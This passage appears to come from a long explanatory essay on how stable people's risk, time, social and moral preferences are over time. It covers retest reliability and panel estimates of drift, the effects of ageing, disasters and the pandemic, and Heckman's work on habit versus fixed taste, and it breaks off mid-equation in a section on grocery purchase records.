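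The three kinds of measure were similar in how much of the reliable variance could change and how fast it changed. Tasks therefore have lower retest correlations than ratings mainly because of noise and short-lived states, not because what they measure drifts faster. With the change and s of the example above, a reliability of 0.61 gives a retest correlation of about 0.40 after five years, and a reliability of 0.25 gives about 0.17. The correlation for ratings falls more in absolute terms because it starts higher. Bagaïni and colleagues found this pattern in the data, with a substantial decline for ratings and frequency reports and a milder one for tasks.

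An earlier and smaller meta-analysis by Mata and colleagues estimated the five-year correlations at around 0.5 for self-reports and 0.2 for choices between lotteries. It found little further decline in self-reports over ten years, but most of its evidence for such long intervals came from one German panel.

The estimate for tasks is less certain than the others because tasks supplied only 1,674 of the 74,264 correlations, mostly over shorter intervals. The panel a correlation came from accounted for 19 per cent of the variance in retest correlations, more than any other factor. The researchers could only guess at the reasons, such as differences in the quality of data collection.

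Self-ratings were most stable in middle age, as were reports of smoking, drinking and drug use. The stability of the tasks showed no clear relation to age. Self-ratings and frequency reports were on average somewhat less stable than the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). The tasks were less reliable than all the other psychological measures compared, including measures of affect (how people feel).

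The figure of 0.91 for smoking is as high as those for many good psychological tests, but it isn't good evidence of a lasting taste for risk. People may smoke as much this year as last because they are addicted. Bagaïni and colleagues make a similar point about opportunity, since someone who owns a car has more chances to drive dangerously than someone who doesn't.

### Agreement between measures

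Suppose a woman has smoked for twenty years and kept all her savings in the bank throughout. Both habits have lasted, but her smoking suggests that she likes risk, while her saving suggests that she avoids it. If many people are like her, measures of smoking and investment could each have a high retest correlation even if there is no general risk preference.

Researchers check whether people who score high on one measure also score high on others. Bagaïni and colleagues calculated 65,432 correlations between measures that the same people answered in the same wave of a panel. The average was only 0.17, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.14 to 0.19. Correlations were higher when the measures were of the same kind and covered the same part of life.

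Two measures of the same trait could correlate weakly because of noise. If they reflect exactly the same trait and their noise is independent, their correlation is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. We can compare this maximum with the correlations in the panels.

| Pair of measures | Ceiling if both reflect one trait | Average correlation found |
|---|---|---|
| Two self-ratings | 0.61 | 0.41 |
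| Two frequency reports | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Two tasks | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| A self-rating and a frequency report | 0.60 | About 0.1 or less |
| A self-rating and a task | 0.39 | About 0.1 or less |

The ceilings are rough because they use the average reliability of each kind of measure. A passing mood can also raise the correlation between two tests taken on the same day. Still, noise can't explain why self-ratings and frequency reports agree so little. Both are fairly reliable, so they should correlate at about 0.6 if they measured the same trait.

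Bagaïni and colleagues tested the noise explanation in another way. If all the measures reflected one trait with different amounts of noise, pairs of reliable measures would agree much more than pairs of unreliable ones. But reliability explained less than 1 per cent of the variance in the correlations between measures. Whether the two measures covered the same domain explained 11 per cent, and whether they were the same kind of measure explained 7.5 per cent.

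This is strong evidence against a single trait behind all 358 measures. It doesn't rule out that noise lowers the average correlation, because it concerns only why some pairs of measures agree more than others. Noise probably does lower the average for tasks. Two tasks correlate at 0.20 on average, not far below the 0.25 that their noise would allow, so the tasks in these panels may have more in common than their low correlations suggest. This may be partly because they all dealt with gambling, investment, insurance or work.

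### A general factor of risk preference

Frey, Pedroni and colleagues had reached a more favourable conclusion about a general trait eight years earlier, in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits* (2017). They gave 39 measures, which took a whole day to complete, to 1,507 adults aged 20 to 36 in Basel and Berlin. The measures were 22 self-ratings, 8 frequency reports and 9 scores from behavioural tasks. In some tasks people chose between lotteries, and in others they turned over cards or pumped up a simulated balloon that might burst.

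The researchers then looked for a general factor, meaning a single score that partly predicts a person's results on all the measures, as general intelligence partly predicts results on many mental tests. Their model also included seven narrower factors, such as risk-taking in traffic or with health, each affecting only some of the measures.

The researchers found a general factor, which they called R. All the factors together explained 31 per cent of the variance in the measures, and R accounted for 61 per cent of that, or about 19 per cent of the total. R explained a substantial part of the variance in many self-ratings and frequency reports, including reports of smoking, but almost none in the laboratory choice tasks. When the researchers applied a stricter rule for including measures, no tasks remained in the model.

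The tasks also correlated weakly with one another, at 0.08 on average. When people were ranked by how much risk they took in each task, their average ranks were spread almost exactly as they would have been if the ranks had been random. People who consistently took more risks than most would have had high average ranks. Correcting the correlations for noise raised them, but a clear gap between tasks and self-reports remained.

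Six months later, 109 of the participants took all the measures again. The average retest correlation was 0.68 for self-ratings, 0.65 for frequency reports and 0.46 for tasks. The retest correlation for R was 0.85.

R could be so stable even though the ratings behind it correlated with each other at only 0.20 on average, because averaging many ratings largely cancels out the noise and the peculiarities of each question. The average of 22 such ratings would correlate at about 0.85 with the average of another 22 of the same kind. This also reconciles the general factor with the low average correlation in the meta-analysis, since a score built from many questions about risk can be reliable even when a person's answer to one question is a poor guide to their answer to another.

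The rise in the six-month retest correlation from about 0.68 for individual ratings to 0.85 for the combined score is evidence that the ratings had something lasting in common. Averaging cancels noise, but it would have left the correlation at about 0.68 if the ratings had nothing in common, and lower if they shared only a passing mood. Frey and colleagues contrast this result with one of their seven narrower factors, which combined several tasks involving lotteries and had a retest correlation not much better than those of the individual tasks.

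### Choices about time and other people

Economists have also retested how people weigh earlier against later rewards. Meier and Sprenger (2015), in *Temporal Stability of Time Preferences*, studied people who came to a centre in Boston in 2007 and 2008 for free help with their tax returns. Each participant made 22 choices between $50 and a smaller amount paid one or six months sooner. A tenth of participants, picked at random, received the amount they had chosen in one of the 22 choices.

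The choices of the group as a whole were almost identical in the two years. Individually, the 203 people who took part both times and never switched back and forth within a list made the same choice in 73 per cent of cases, and the correlation between their choices in the two years was 0.46.

Part of such a correlation can arise without any lasting difference between people. Everyone finds $49 now more tempting than $14 now, so even people with identical tastes will tend to repeat some choices. Meier and Sprenger simulated people who all had the same fixed preferences and made errors at the rate estimated from the real data. The simulated people's choices in the two years correlated at only 0.09.

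Cutting the error rate by more than two thirds raised the simulated correlation to 0.45. But more than 99 per cent of the simulated people then switched back and forth within a list, compared with 14 per cent of the real participants. Lasting differences between people therefore explain the real choices better than identical tastes plus noise. The point in each list at which a person switched from the sooner to the later payment correlated at 0.43 across the two years, which also suggests lasting differences.

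The measures that economists usually calculate from such choices were less stable. The correlation was 0.36 for present bias, the extra weight a person gives to money available now, and 0.25 for the monthly discount factor, which measures how much a month's delay reduces the value of a payment. Each measure combines a person's switching points from several lists, so it is affected by the noise in all of them. In both years, 113 of the same people rated their willingness to take risks, and those ratings correlated at 0.58.

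People who took part twice were older and better off than those who didn't return, so these results may not apply to everyone who came to the centre. Changes in income, work and family explained little about whose choices had changed.

Wölbert and Riedl (2013), in *Measuring Time and Risk Preferences*, found higher correlations over a shorter interval. They tested 144 students in Maastricht and retested 53 of them five to ten weeks later, without telling them that it would be the same experiment. Three sets of choices between earlier and later payments each gave an estimate of a student's discount rate. Within the first session, the three estimates correlated at 0.80 to 0.87. Between sessions, each estimate correlated with its retest value at 0.61 to 0.68. The difference suggests that the instability came from changes in tastes, moods or circumstances between the sessions as well as from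 momentary slips. Some students may also have remembered their earlier answers within a session, which would have made the difference larger.

The same students also valued 20 lotteries by comparing each with a list of sure payments. Their estimated risk aversion had a retest correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.25 for tasks in the panels. That estimate is uncertain because it comes from only 53 people, but the true value is unlikely to be below about 0.6. So lottery tasks can be reliable if people answer many questions, are comfortable with numbers and take the retest within weeks. The number of questions mattered, since the correlations for individual lotteries were only 0.36 to 0.68.

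Much less is known about social preferences, such as how much people will give up to benefit others. *Stability of Experimental and Survey Measures of Risk, Time, and Social Preferences* (Chuang and Schechter, 2015) reviews the retests available at the time, and only one of the experiments on social preferences had more than 100 participants. In that study, Carlsson and colleagues (2014) had 196 people in Vietnam play a public good game, in which players decide how much to contribute to a fund that benefits everyone in the group. Contributions six years apart correlated at 0.12 to 0.28.

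The other results in the review range from −0.15 to 0.69, but they come from groups of 22 to 40 German students. The 0.69 comes from 22 students who played a trust game twice, a year apart. With so few people, the true correlation could be from about 0.4 to 0.9. Chuang and Schechter also warn that researchers who find no correlation may not publish, so the published results may exaggerate how persistent preferences are.

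Researchers surveyed households and ran experiments in villages in rural Paraguay four times between 2002 and 2010. Answers to survey questions about social preferences were very stable. In the experiments, measures of risk preference were almost uncorrelated over time. Measures of time and social preferences were weakly positively correlated, but the estimates were imprecise.

The villagers may still have had lasting attitudes to risk despite these results. Half of them had five years of schooling or less, and Chuang and Schechter suggest that the experiments were much harder for them to understand than the survey questions. Many of the games also differed from year to year. Villagers whose partner had been generous in an earlier game tended to be more generous in later games, which the researchers attribute more to learning about the game than to a change in preferences.

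### Why self-reports are more stable than choices in tasks

Self-ratings may be more stable than task results because they measure something that lasts longer. A question about risk in general covers a person's whole life, while a task covers a few lotteries in a particular format. Frey and colleagues suggest that people construct a preference on the spot when a task is unfamiliar, and that different formats make them think about different things. If so, a task measures a passing state rather than the trait that a self-rating measures.

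The Maastricht results count against a strong version of this idea, because the students' choices between lotteries were very similar after several weeks. The results fit a weaker version better: the tasks measure something lasting but narrow. Wölbert and Riedl found that students who took more risks in the lotteries also rated themselves as more willing to take risks with investments, with a correlation of about 0.3. Their lottery choices were unrelated to their self-ratings for driving, sport or health. Students who were impatient about money in the experiment reported saving less, but they weren't more impulsive in general.

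Self-ratings might also be stable because people have stable ways of answering questionnaires. Someone who thinks of herself as adventurous, or who tends to pick high numbers on any scale, will give similar answers every year. This would raise the ratings' retest correlations and make different ratings agree with each other, so it could produce something that looks like R.

There are two reasons to doubt that this is the whole explanation. First, a general tendency to describe oneself as risky should affect people's reports of drinking and driving as well as their ratings, but in the panels ratings and frequency reports hardly agreed. A habit that affects only rating scales could still play a part. Second, Frey and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of research on impulsivity in which self-reports correlated at about 0.5 with descriptions by people who knew the person, while behavioural tasks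 correlated with those descriptions at only about 0.1. Self-reports therefore contain information that others can observe, though a friend may have heard and accepted what someone says about herself.

Averaging is the explanation with the most direct support. To rate her willingness to take risks, a person may recall several occasions when she took or avoided a risk and average over them, whereas a task measures her on only one occasion. If each remembered occasion has the same reliability as one task session, 0.25, the average of five would have a reliability of 5 × 0.25/(1 + 4 × 0.25), or about 0.63, close to the 0.61 for self-ratings in the panels.

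The many choices within a task don't provide the same benefit, because a bad mood or a misunderstanding can affect all the choices someone makes in one session. Researchers could test this explanation by giving people the same tasks on five separate days and averaging the results. If averaging over occasions accounts for the gap, the tasks should be about as reliable as the ratings. If they are still much less reliable, the gap must have another cause, such as a difference in content.

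A rating that sums up remembered occasions would also be slow to reflect a real change in preference. Someone who lost her taste for risk last month still remembers ten years of riding motorcycles, so she may rate herself much as she did before, even though she would now turn down risks she used to take.

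## Measurement error, slow drift and shocks in long panels

If a retest correlation of 0.70 after one year were below 1 entirely because of steady drift, today's differences between people would almost disappear within a decade. If noise were the cause, they could last much longer. The meta-analysis of risk measures separated drift from noise by comparing retests over many intervals, but three waves are enough to do this in a panel where people answer the same questions every year.

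### A preference that depends on its own past

Salamanca (2018), in *The Dynamic Properties of Economic Preferences*, starts with two equations. In the first, a person's score P in year t is the sum of her latent preference L, which nobody observes, and a measurement error ε:

P_t = L_t + ε_t

In the second, her latent preference is a fraction α of what it was a year earlier, plus a shock η:

L_t = αL_{t−1} + η_t

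Here L is her distance from the average. If α is 0.9, someone 2 points above average this year will be 1.8 points above it next year, unless a shock moves her. The full model also includes characteristics such as age and income, so people in different circumstances can drift towards different levels.

To estimate α from scores alone, we can replace L_{t−1} with P_{t−1} − ε_{t−1}:

P_t = αP_{t−1} + (η_t + ε_t − αε_{t−1})

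An ordinary regression of this year's score on last year's underestimates α, because last year's error is part of P_{t−1} and also appears in the brackets with a minus sign. Someone who scored high last year partly through a careless answer will tend to score lower this year, which looks the same in the regression as a change in her preference. The estimate is roughly α multiplied by the reliability of the score.

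Salamanca's solution is to use the score from two years ago as what economists call an instrument. It is related to last year's score, because both depend on the person's latent preference, but it has no connection with last year's error. If V is the variance of the latent preference two years ago, then

covariance of P_t and P_{t−2} = α²V

covariance of P_{t−1} and P_{t−2} = αV

and dividing the first by the second gives α.

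Suppose the reliability is 0.7, α is 0.97, and we select people who scored 1 point above average two years ago. Their mean score was 0.68 points above average last year (0.7 × 0.97) and is 0.66 points above average this year. Most of the first fall comes from measurement error, because some of them scored high by chance two years ago. The second fall, of 3 per cent, is real drift, because we did not select anyone by last year's score.

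### Risk aversion and patience in the Netherlands

Salamanca applied this method to a Dutch household panel. Respondents rated every year how much they agreed with six statements about financial risk, such as "I want to be certain that my investments are safe". For part of the period, they also rated ten statements about the present and the future, which he used to measure patience. He rescaled both totals to have a variance of 1. The main estimates use 10,826 observations of 2,964 people for risk aversion and 3,710 observations of 1,473 people for patience.

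| | Risk aversion | Patience |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly persistence, ordinary regression | 0.699 | 0.647 |
| Yearly persistence (α), earlier wave as instrument | 0.970 | 0.984 |
| The same, controlling for age, income and other characteristics | 0.966 | 0.985 |
| Variance of the measurement error | 0.296 | 0.358 |
| Variance of the yearly shocks | 0.048 | 0.000 |

The figures are consistent with each other. An error variance of 0.296 implies a reliability of 0.704, and multiplying that by 0.970 gives 0.68, close to the 0.699 from the ordinary regression.

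Salamanca compared changes over different intervals to separate the error from the shocks. If α is close to 1, the variance of a one-year change is about σ²_η + 2σ²_ε, where σ²_η is the variance of the shocks and σ²_ε that of the error. The variance of a two-year change is about 2σ²_η + 2σ²_ε. The error adds the same amount to both because each change involves two scores, so the increase comes from the shocks. With the Dutch figures for risk aversion, the variance would rise only from about 0.64 over one year to 0.69 over two.

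The correction matters much more over longer periods. A researcher who ignored measurement error and compounded 0.699 over five years would expect a correlation of only 0.17 (0.699⁵) between people's risk aversion now and in five years. The corrected figure of 0.966 gives 0.84 (0.966⁵). The measured scores would correlate at about 0.59 (0.84 × 0.705), because measurement error lowers the correlation only once, however long the interval.

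Small yearly changes still add up. If latent preferences correlate at 0.966 from one year to the next, they correlate at 0.71 over ten years, so the earlier preference accounts for only half (0.71²) of the variance in the later one. Salamanca concludes that researchers can treat both preferences as fixed over a few years, and a simulation in the same paper suggests a limit of about four. He simulated 3,000 people whose risk aversion drifted at the estimated rate and affected an outcome such as how they invested. When he predicted the outcome from risk aversion measured more than four years earlier, the estimated effect differed significantly from the true one.

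### Limits of the model

The ordinary standard errors suggest that α is below 1 for risk aversion but could be exactly 1 for patience. These errors may be misleading when α is close to 1, so Salamanca also used a test designed for that case. It requires a balanced panel, in which everyone answers in the same number of consecutive years. He ran the test on panels of every possible length, and it rejected perfect stability in most of them, for patience as well as risk aversion.

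But four of the rejections came from estimates above 1, which would mean that differences between people grow over time. The estimates ranged from 0.79 to 1.17, and the highest came from a panel with only 21 observations. The tests are evidence against preferences that never change, but they don't give a reliable rate of change.

If α is exactly 1, shocks never fade, but preferences can still change. Suppose α is 1 and the latent variance starts at 0.7. Without shocks, each person keeps the same preference for life. If the shocks have a variance of 0.05 a year, after 14 years they add another 0.7 to the variance, as much as the original differences between people, and the correlation with the starting preferences falls to 0.71. Salamanca therefore judges stability by both α and the size of the shocks.

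A single α also can't distinguish slow drift in the whole preference from faster drift around a permanent component. If three quarters of the latent variance were permanent and the rest had a yearly persistence of 0.8, the instrument method would estimate α at 0.958. Over 15 years, that estimate implies a correlation of 0.53, but the true correlation would be 0.76. Economists often deal with permanent differences by subtracting each person's average from her scores, but Salamanca rejects that method here because it would leave only noise if preferences were perfectly stable. He also estimated persistence directly over longer intervals and reports that both preferences remained relatively unchanged for over a decade.

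A more serious problem, which the meta-analysis shares, is that anything lasting in the answers, including permanent error, counts as part of the preference. If errors carry over for a year or two, a researcher can use an even earlier wave as the instrument, but no wave is early enough to remove a permanent error. A habit of agreeing with every statement is less of a worry because half the statements in each index are scored in reverse, so its effect would largely cancel out.

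Salamanca split each set of statements in two and used one half as the instrument for the other half from the same day. The estimates of α fell to 0.806 for risk aversion and 0.729 for patience. He attributes the drop to correlated errors from moods or other influences that affected all of a person's answers that day, which this version of the method can't remove. If that is the whole explanation, about a sixth of the variation the two halves shared for risk aversion, and about a quarter for patience, had disappeared by the next year. The much higher estimates in the main analysis therefore describe only the part of a preference that outlasts such moods.

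Studies elsewhere suggest that the Dutch result holds in some populations but not others. *Stability of risk preferences in the presence of misclassification* (2012) corrects for people in a German panel who tick the wrong category, and concludes that risk preferences are "relatively stable but far from constant". In *Time-stability of risk preferences* (2023), Salamanca, Cardak and colleagues used a related method on eight large datasets. They found that risk preferences were very stable in developed countries, except among people with low incomes in the United States, and unstable in developing countries.

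### Ageing and experience

A shock in Salamanca's model is any lasting change that the recorded characteristics don't predict. Other researchers have studied what changes preferences, beginning with age.

Suppose a survey in 2010 finds that 60-year-olds are less willing to take risks than 30-year-olds. Ageing may have made them more cautious, or people born in 1950 may always have been more cautious than people born in 1980. Following the same people over time doesn't settle which explanation is right, because anyone who grows ten years older also lives through ten years of history. Age is the current year minus the year of birth, so a regression can't estimate separate effects of age, current year and birth year without a further assumption.

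Dohmen, Falk and colleagues (2017), in *Risk Attitudes Across The Life Course*, used economic growth in place of the calendar year because growth does not follow a straight line over time. They had 35,173 observations from the Dutch panel that Salamanca used, with the same six statements about risk, and 120,837 from a German panel in which people rate their general willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. Willingness to take risks fell steadily from early adulthood until about 65, and more slowly after that.

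This result depends on the assumption that the calendar year matters only through growth. If people of all ages had been getting more cautious for some other reason, the method could attribute part of that change to ageing. Dohmen and colleagues also checked whether older people simply see more danger in the same situation. In a separate German sample, people chose between lotteries with stated odds and real payments, and the pattern by age was similar.

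The decline is consistent with the high persistence in Salamanca's estimates, because a shift shared by everyone would not affect them. He found that age, income and other characteristics predicted how risk-averse people were, but not how their risk aversion would change over the next year. We should expect this if the effect of ageing is spread over forty years, since one year's effect is tiny compared with measurement error with a standard deviation of about 0.54.

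People change at different rates, and not in every part of their lives. *Risk-Taking Propensity Changes, Especially in Young Adulthood and in Older Age*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, describes a study that followed people for up to ten years. With age, willingness to take risks fell most in work and recreation, but social risk-taking hardly changed.

The economic events people live through may also affect their preferences. In 2011, Ulrike Malmendier and Stefan Nagel found that the stock returns people have experienced affect how much financial risk they take. According to Dohmen and colleagues, distant experiences mattered as well as recent ones, since people who had lived through the Great Depression were less willing to take financial risks than those who had not.

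These differences may come from beliefs rather than taste, since someone who has seen shares collapse may expect them to collapse again. Researchers need to ask about risks with stated odds to tell the two apart.

### The 2011 earthquake in Japan

A national survey in Japan asked a question of this kind in January and February 2011, just before the earthquake of 11 March, and again a year later. Respondents said whether they would buy a ticket with a 50 per cent chance of winning ¥100,000 (about $1,000) at each of eight prices between ¥10 and ¥50,000. The highest price a person accepts measures her willingness to take risks. *Do Risk Preferences Change?* (Hanaoka, Shigeoka and Watanabe, 2018) compares changes in the answers of 3,221 people in 226 municipalities with how strongly the ground shook in each municipality.

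Men became more willing to take risks where the shaking was stronger. An increase of two points on the Japanese intensity scale, which corresponds to a tenfold increase in ground acceleration, reduced their measured risk aversion by 5.3 per cent of its average before the earthquake, or about half the earlier gap between men and women. Men in the hardest-hit places also gambled more. Women showed no consistent pattern. The effect on men was almost as large five years after the earthquake.

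The researchers checked several other explanations. Controlling for changes in income, assets and property prices hardly affected the result, and they found no sign that cautious people had moved away. But few of the people surveyed lived where the tsunami struck, so the result mostly concerns people who went through a strong earthquake without losing their homes or families. The question was also hypothetical, so no one had to pay for a ticket.

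Hanaoka and colleagues needed a survey from before the earthquake to detect its effect on men's risk tolerance. When they used only the answers from afterwards, men in places with stronger shaking no longer appeared more tolerant of risk. Suppose men in a badly shaken town went from 4 to 5 on a scale of risk tolerance, while men in an unaffected town were at 5 all along. A survey taken only afterwards would show no difference between the towns. The places in the study did differ beforehand, since risk-averse people tended to live where the estimated danger of a major earthquake was lower.

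This may explain some of the disagreement among earlier studies, most of which had data only from after the event. Studies of natural disasters in Indonesia and Thailand found that people became more risk-averse, whereas studies of Hurricane Katrina and the civil conflict in Burundi found the opposite. But the events also differed, so the effects may really have gone in different directions.

The lasting effect in Japan fits a model in which preferences drift slowly. With an α of 0.966, 87 per cent of a shock present after one year would remain after five. The comparison is loose because the Dutch survey measured risk aversion differently, but in both cases a change in preference lasted for years. A high α is therefore compatible with large changes in preference, as long as they are rare or affect few people.

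### Conflicting results from the pandemic

Researchers also used the COVID-19 pandemic to compare preferences before and after a shock, but the results depended on the measure. *On the Stability of Risk Preferences* (Adema, Nikolka and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 303 students in Czechia, India, Mexico and Spain in 2019 and again in the winter of 2020–21. The students rated their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10 and chose how much of a possible €100 prize to put into an asset with an even chance of paying 2.5 times the amount invested or nothing.

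The students' average self-rating fell from 5.98 to 5.59, which suggests they had become more cautious, but the average amount they invested rose from €41.90 to €48.40, which suggests the opposite. Adema and colleagues suggest that the self-rating covers risks to health, which the pandemic had made more prominent, while the task involves only money and known odds. If so, both measures could be accurate but reflect different preferences.

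It is less clear that the pandemic caused either change. The study had no comparison group that avoided the pandemic, and by then the students were older and had seen the investment task before. Self-ratings fell most among women under 21, and investment rose most among men of 21 and over, but these groups contained only 91 and 72 people. Among the other pandemic studies that Adema and colleagues review, those with small samples had mixed and often insignificant results, while large German panels showed a modest fall in self-rated willingness to take risks, particularly among people who had lost a lot of money.

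Some changes in preferences may be too brief to appear in a comparison of two surveys. Goossens and Knoef (2025), in *Time-varying risk and time preferences*, collected answers in the Netherlands on almost every day of March 2020 and most days of December 2020. They estimated risk aversion from how people divided money between risky and delayed payments. The median was 1.687 in March and 1.688 in December, so comparing only the two medians would show almost no change.

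Within those months, however, respondents were more cautious and more patient on days when hospital admissions for COVID-19 were rising fast. When daily admissions rose by 73 percentage points more than usual (two standard deviations), the model predicted that median risk aversion would increase from 1.687 to 1.774 and that the yearly rate at which people discounted later payments would fall from 2.3 to 0.8 per cent.

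Goossens and Knoef take this to mean that preferences changed from day to day, perhaps because of fear. But only 246 of the 2,020 people who took part in March answered a second time, in December, so the daily pattern comes mostly from comparing different people who answered on different days. The researchers controlled for age, income, education and other characteristics, but people who answer a survey on an alarming day may differ in ways that nobody recorded. Simpler measures of the same preferences showed no daily variation. The researchers think these measures were too coarse to detect it, but the variation could also be peculiar to the more complicated method.

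### A lasting mean with variation around it

In Schildberg-Hörisch's framework, a person's risk preference varies systematically around a fairly stable mean. The framework covers both lasting changes from ageing, crises and disasters and short-lived changes from stress, emotion or depleted self-control.

Suppose a man rates his willingness to take risks at 6 on ordinary days and at 4 on the one day in five when he is under stress. His answers to two surveys on unrelated days will differ 32 per cent of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8), though he makes no mistakes and his disposition never changes. A researcher who also measured his stress could predict every answer.

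Salamanca's model would treat this man's stressful days as measurement error, so part of the error variance of 0.296 for risk aversion may be a real but temporary change in preferences. Whether to treat such changes as noise depends on the purpose of the measurement, because a bad day matters much more for predicting what a person will do that afternoon than for predicting her choices over the next decade.

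Like the claim that tastes are fixed, the framework risks being untestable. If we can describe any change as variation around a stable mean, no evidence could show that the mean had moved. To avoid this, we need to measure the cause of the variation separately and check whether the preference returns when the cause has gone. A preference that falls on stressful days and recovers on calm ones is consistent with a stable mean. After the Japanese earthquake, however, men's answers still differed five years later, although the shaking was over within minutes, so the simpler explanation is that the mean itself had moved.

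### Repeated moral judgements

Most of this evidence concerns risk and patience. Whether moral judgements are stable also matters in practice, because developers who want an AI system to follow people's moral preferences usually collect them only once. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) tested in *Moral Change or Noise?* whether these preferences last even two weeks.

Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. The descriptions listed eight features, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children, life years to be gained and past violent crimes. Participants completed up to five sessions, each with 60 pairs of patients. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the order of the features and the position of the patients shuffled so that people wouldn't recognise them. The results cover the 404 of 1,410 participants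 who passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions.

On average, participants departed from their own usual answer to a repeated pair about 6 to 20 per cent of the time. For comparison, someone who tossed a coin every time would do so in 34 to 38 per cent of cases, depending on the number of sessions. (The figure is below 50 per cent because the "usual" answer is whichever one the person happened to give more often.)

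People changed their answers significantly more often for the four harder pairs, in which the features were evenly divided between the patients, than for the two easiest, in which seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other. They also changed their answers more if they weighed many features or, to a lesser extent, took longer to decide. Keswani and colleagues take this as evidence that instability is not just random noise, since it depends on how people deliberate.

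The result about difficulty doesn't justify that strong a conclusion. Under the single-ranking noise model, a person with a fixed moral ranking and purely random errors would also change her answer more often when the patients are evenly balanced.

A better test is whether agreement falls as the time between sessions grows. The researchers fitted a separate model to each participant's answers in each session, estimating how much weight the participant gave to each feature. They then compared how often the models from two sessions would choose the same patient. Agreement was lower when the sessions were further apart, with a correlation of −0.12. Random errors at a constant rate would reduce agreement equally however far apart the sessions were, so this points to real change. But the correlation is weak, and the researchers report this test only for the fitted models, not for the repeated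 answers themselves.

Their predictions of later answers give some further support. For the 153 participants whose answers and fitted models were both less stable than the median, a model trained on one session made more errors the further ahead it predicted. This trend was significant for three of the four training sessions. Constant noise would have made the predictions poor from the start without making them worse for later sessions.

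For participants whose answers were more stable than the median, the fitted models became simpler over the sessions, as if these participants were relying more on the features they cared about most. They may have been forming a moral preference through practice, or they may have been tired, since judging by one or two features takes less effort than weighing eight. Either would produce the same choices, and Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers will also have to ask people for their reasons.

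## Habit or fixed taste in purchase records

Surveys cover the same people only a few times over the years, but shop records track the same households' purchases every week. Households tend to keep buying the same brands, whether from fixed taste or from habit. An interruption can help to tell the two apart, as it would if Ann's canteen ran out of tea. Discounts on rival brands often interrupt a household's usual purchases.

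### True and spurious state dependence

Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, describes the same problem in research on accidents, unemployment and work. For example, people who have been unemployed are more likely to be unemployed again. One explanation, which Heckman calls true state dependence, is that unemployment changes their preferences, or the prices or constraints they face, so that they behave differently from otherwise identical people who kept their jobs.

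The other explanation is that people differ in ways the researcher has not measured. Someone with poor job prospects is more likely to be unemployed in any given year, so her past unemployment predicts future unemployment even if it does her no lasting harm. Heckman calls this spurious state dependence. In purchase records, the unmeasured difference is usually taste.

Fixed differences in taste can produce very strong spurious state dependence. Suppose half of all households buy Minute Maid orange juice on 90 per cent of occasions and the other half on 10 per cent, and no purchase affects any later one. Of the households that bought Minute Maid last time, 82 per cent will buy it again (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), compared with 18 per cent of those that didn't.

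The two explanations differ on whether temporary measures have lasting effects. If unemployment itself causes later unemployment, a temporary job programme will continue to reduce unemployment after it ends. Similarly, a discount on Minute Maid will increase sales after the price goes back up only if buying it makes people more likely to buy it again.

### An urn that imitates fixed tastes

Even a long record of each person's choices is sometimes not enough to distinguish habit from fixed taste. Heckman uses urns to explain why. Imagine a canteen where the customers all start out identical, each with an urn containing one red ball and one blue ball. Every day, each customer draws a ball, has tea if it is red and coffee if it is blue, and puts it back with another ball of the same colour. Each cup of tea makes the next one more likely, so this is pure habit.

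P(tea, then tea) = 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3

P(tea, then coffee) = 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6

In a second canteen, each customer has a fixed probability p of choosing tea, which her past choices never affect. Customers' values of p are spread evenly between 0 and 1. To find the chance of each sequence, we average over the customers:

P(tea, then tea) = ∫₀¹ p² dp = 1/3

P(tea, then coffee) = ∫₀¹ p(1 − p) dp = 1/6

The match holds for a sequence of any length, with r teas and b coffees in any order. In the first canteen, the urn holds 2 balls at the first draw, 3 at the second, and r + b + 1 at the last. It holds 1 red ball when the customer draws her first tea, 2 when she draws her second, and so on. Blue balls and coffees follow the same pattern. The probability of the sequence is therefore r! b!/(r + b + 1)!, where r! means 1 × 2 × … × r. In the second canteen it is ∫₀¹ pʳ(1 − p)ᵇ dp, which equals the same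 fraction. For example, three teas and a coffee, in any given order, have a probability of 1/20 in both canteens.

The two canteens also give the same forecasts. A customer who has had tea three days running has a 4/5 chance of having it on the fourth. In the first canteen, this is because her urn now holds four red balls and one blue. In the second, it is because people who choose tea three times in a row tend to have a high p. Heckman notes that the equivalence covers a whole family of such urns, each of which matches a population whose fixed tastes follow a Beta distribution. (The even spread is one example of a Beta distribution.)

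An experimenter could easily tell the canteens apart by serving everyone tea on the first day. On the second day, two thirds of customers in the first canteen would choose tea, compared with half in the second. Economists therefore look for events that change what people buy for reasons unrelated to their tastes.

The order of choices can also help distinguish habit from fixed taste. With fixed tastes, tea then coffee is as likely as coffee then tea, because both have probability p(1 − p). The urn shares this property only because tea and coffee are equally habit-forming. If tea added a ball and coffee didn't, tea then coffee would still have a probability of 1/6, but coffee then tea would have a probability of 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/4. Heckman credits this insight to a 1951 paper by Grace Bates and Jerzy Neyman.

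But an effect of order doesn't prove a habit, because tastes may drift. In another of Heckman's urns, someone replaces some of the balls at random after each draw, whatever colour was drawn. A customer whose tastes change in this way will tend to have runs of tea and runs of coffee, although none of her choices affects a later one.

### State dependence without a change in taste

Heckman applied these ideas to a yearly survey of married women in the United States between 1968 and 1974. Among women aged 45 to 59, past work made current work more likely, even after he allowed for unmeasured differences that could change over time. The effect was weak among women aged 30 to 44. Methods that did not properly account for the unmeasured differences greatly overstated the effect of past work.

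Heckman tentatively calculated that, for women of all ages, 49 per cent of the effect came through wages, because experience raised women's pay and higher pay made them more likely to work. A woman who keeps working for this reason need not like her job any more than before, so even true state dependence may not involve a change in preference. The calculation assumes that local unemployment affects women's employment only through their wages, an assumption Heckman admits "could easily be challenged".

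### Discounts on orange juice and margarine

Supermarket discounts lead households to buy brands they would not usually choose. Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2010), in *State dependence and alternative explanations for consumer inertia*, used these discounts to look for habit in grocery purchases. Their earlier working paper (2009) describes the tests in detail. The data cover 355 households that bought refrigerated orange juice and 429 that bought tub margarine in a large Midwestern city between 1993 and 1995.

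In their model, the utility a household gets from brand j on a given shopping trip is

u_j = α_j + βp_j + γL_j + ε_j

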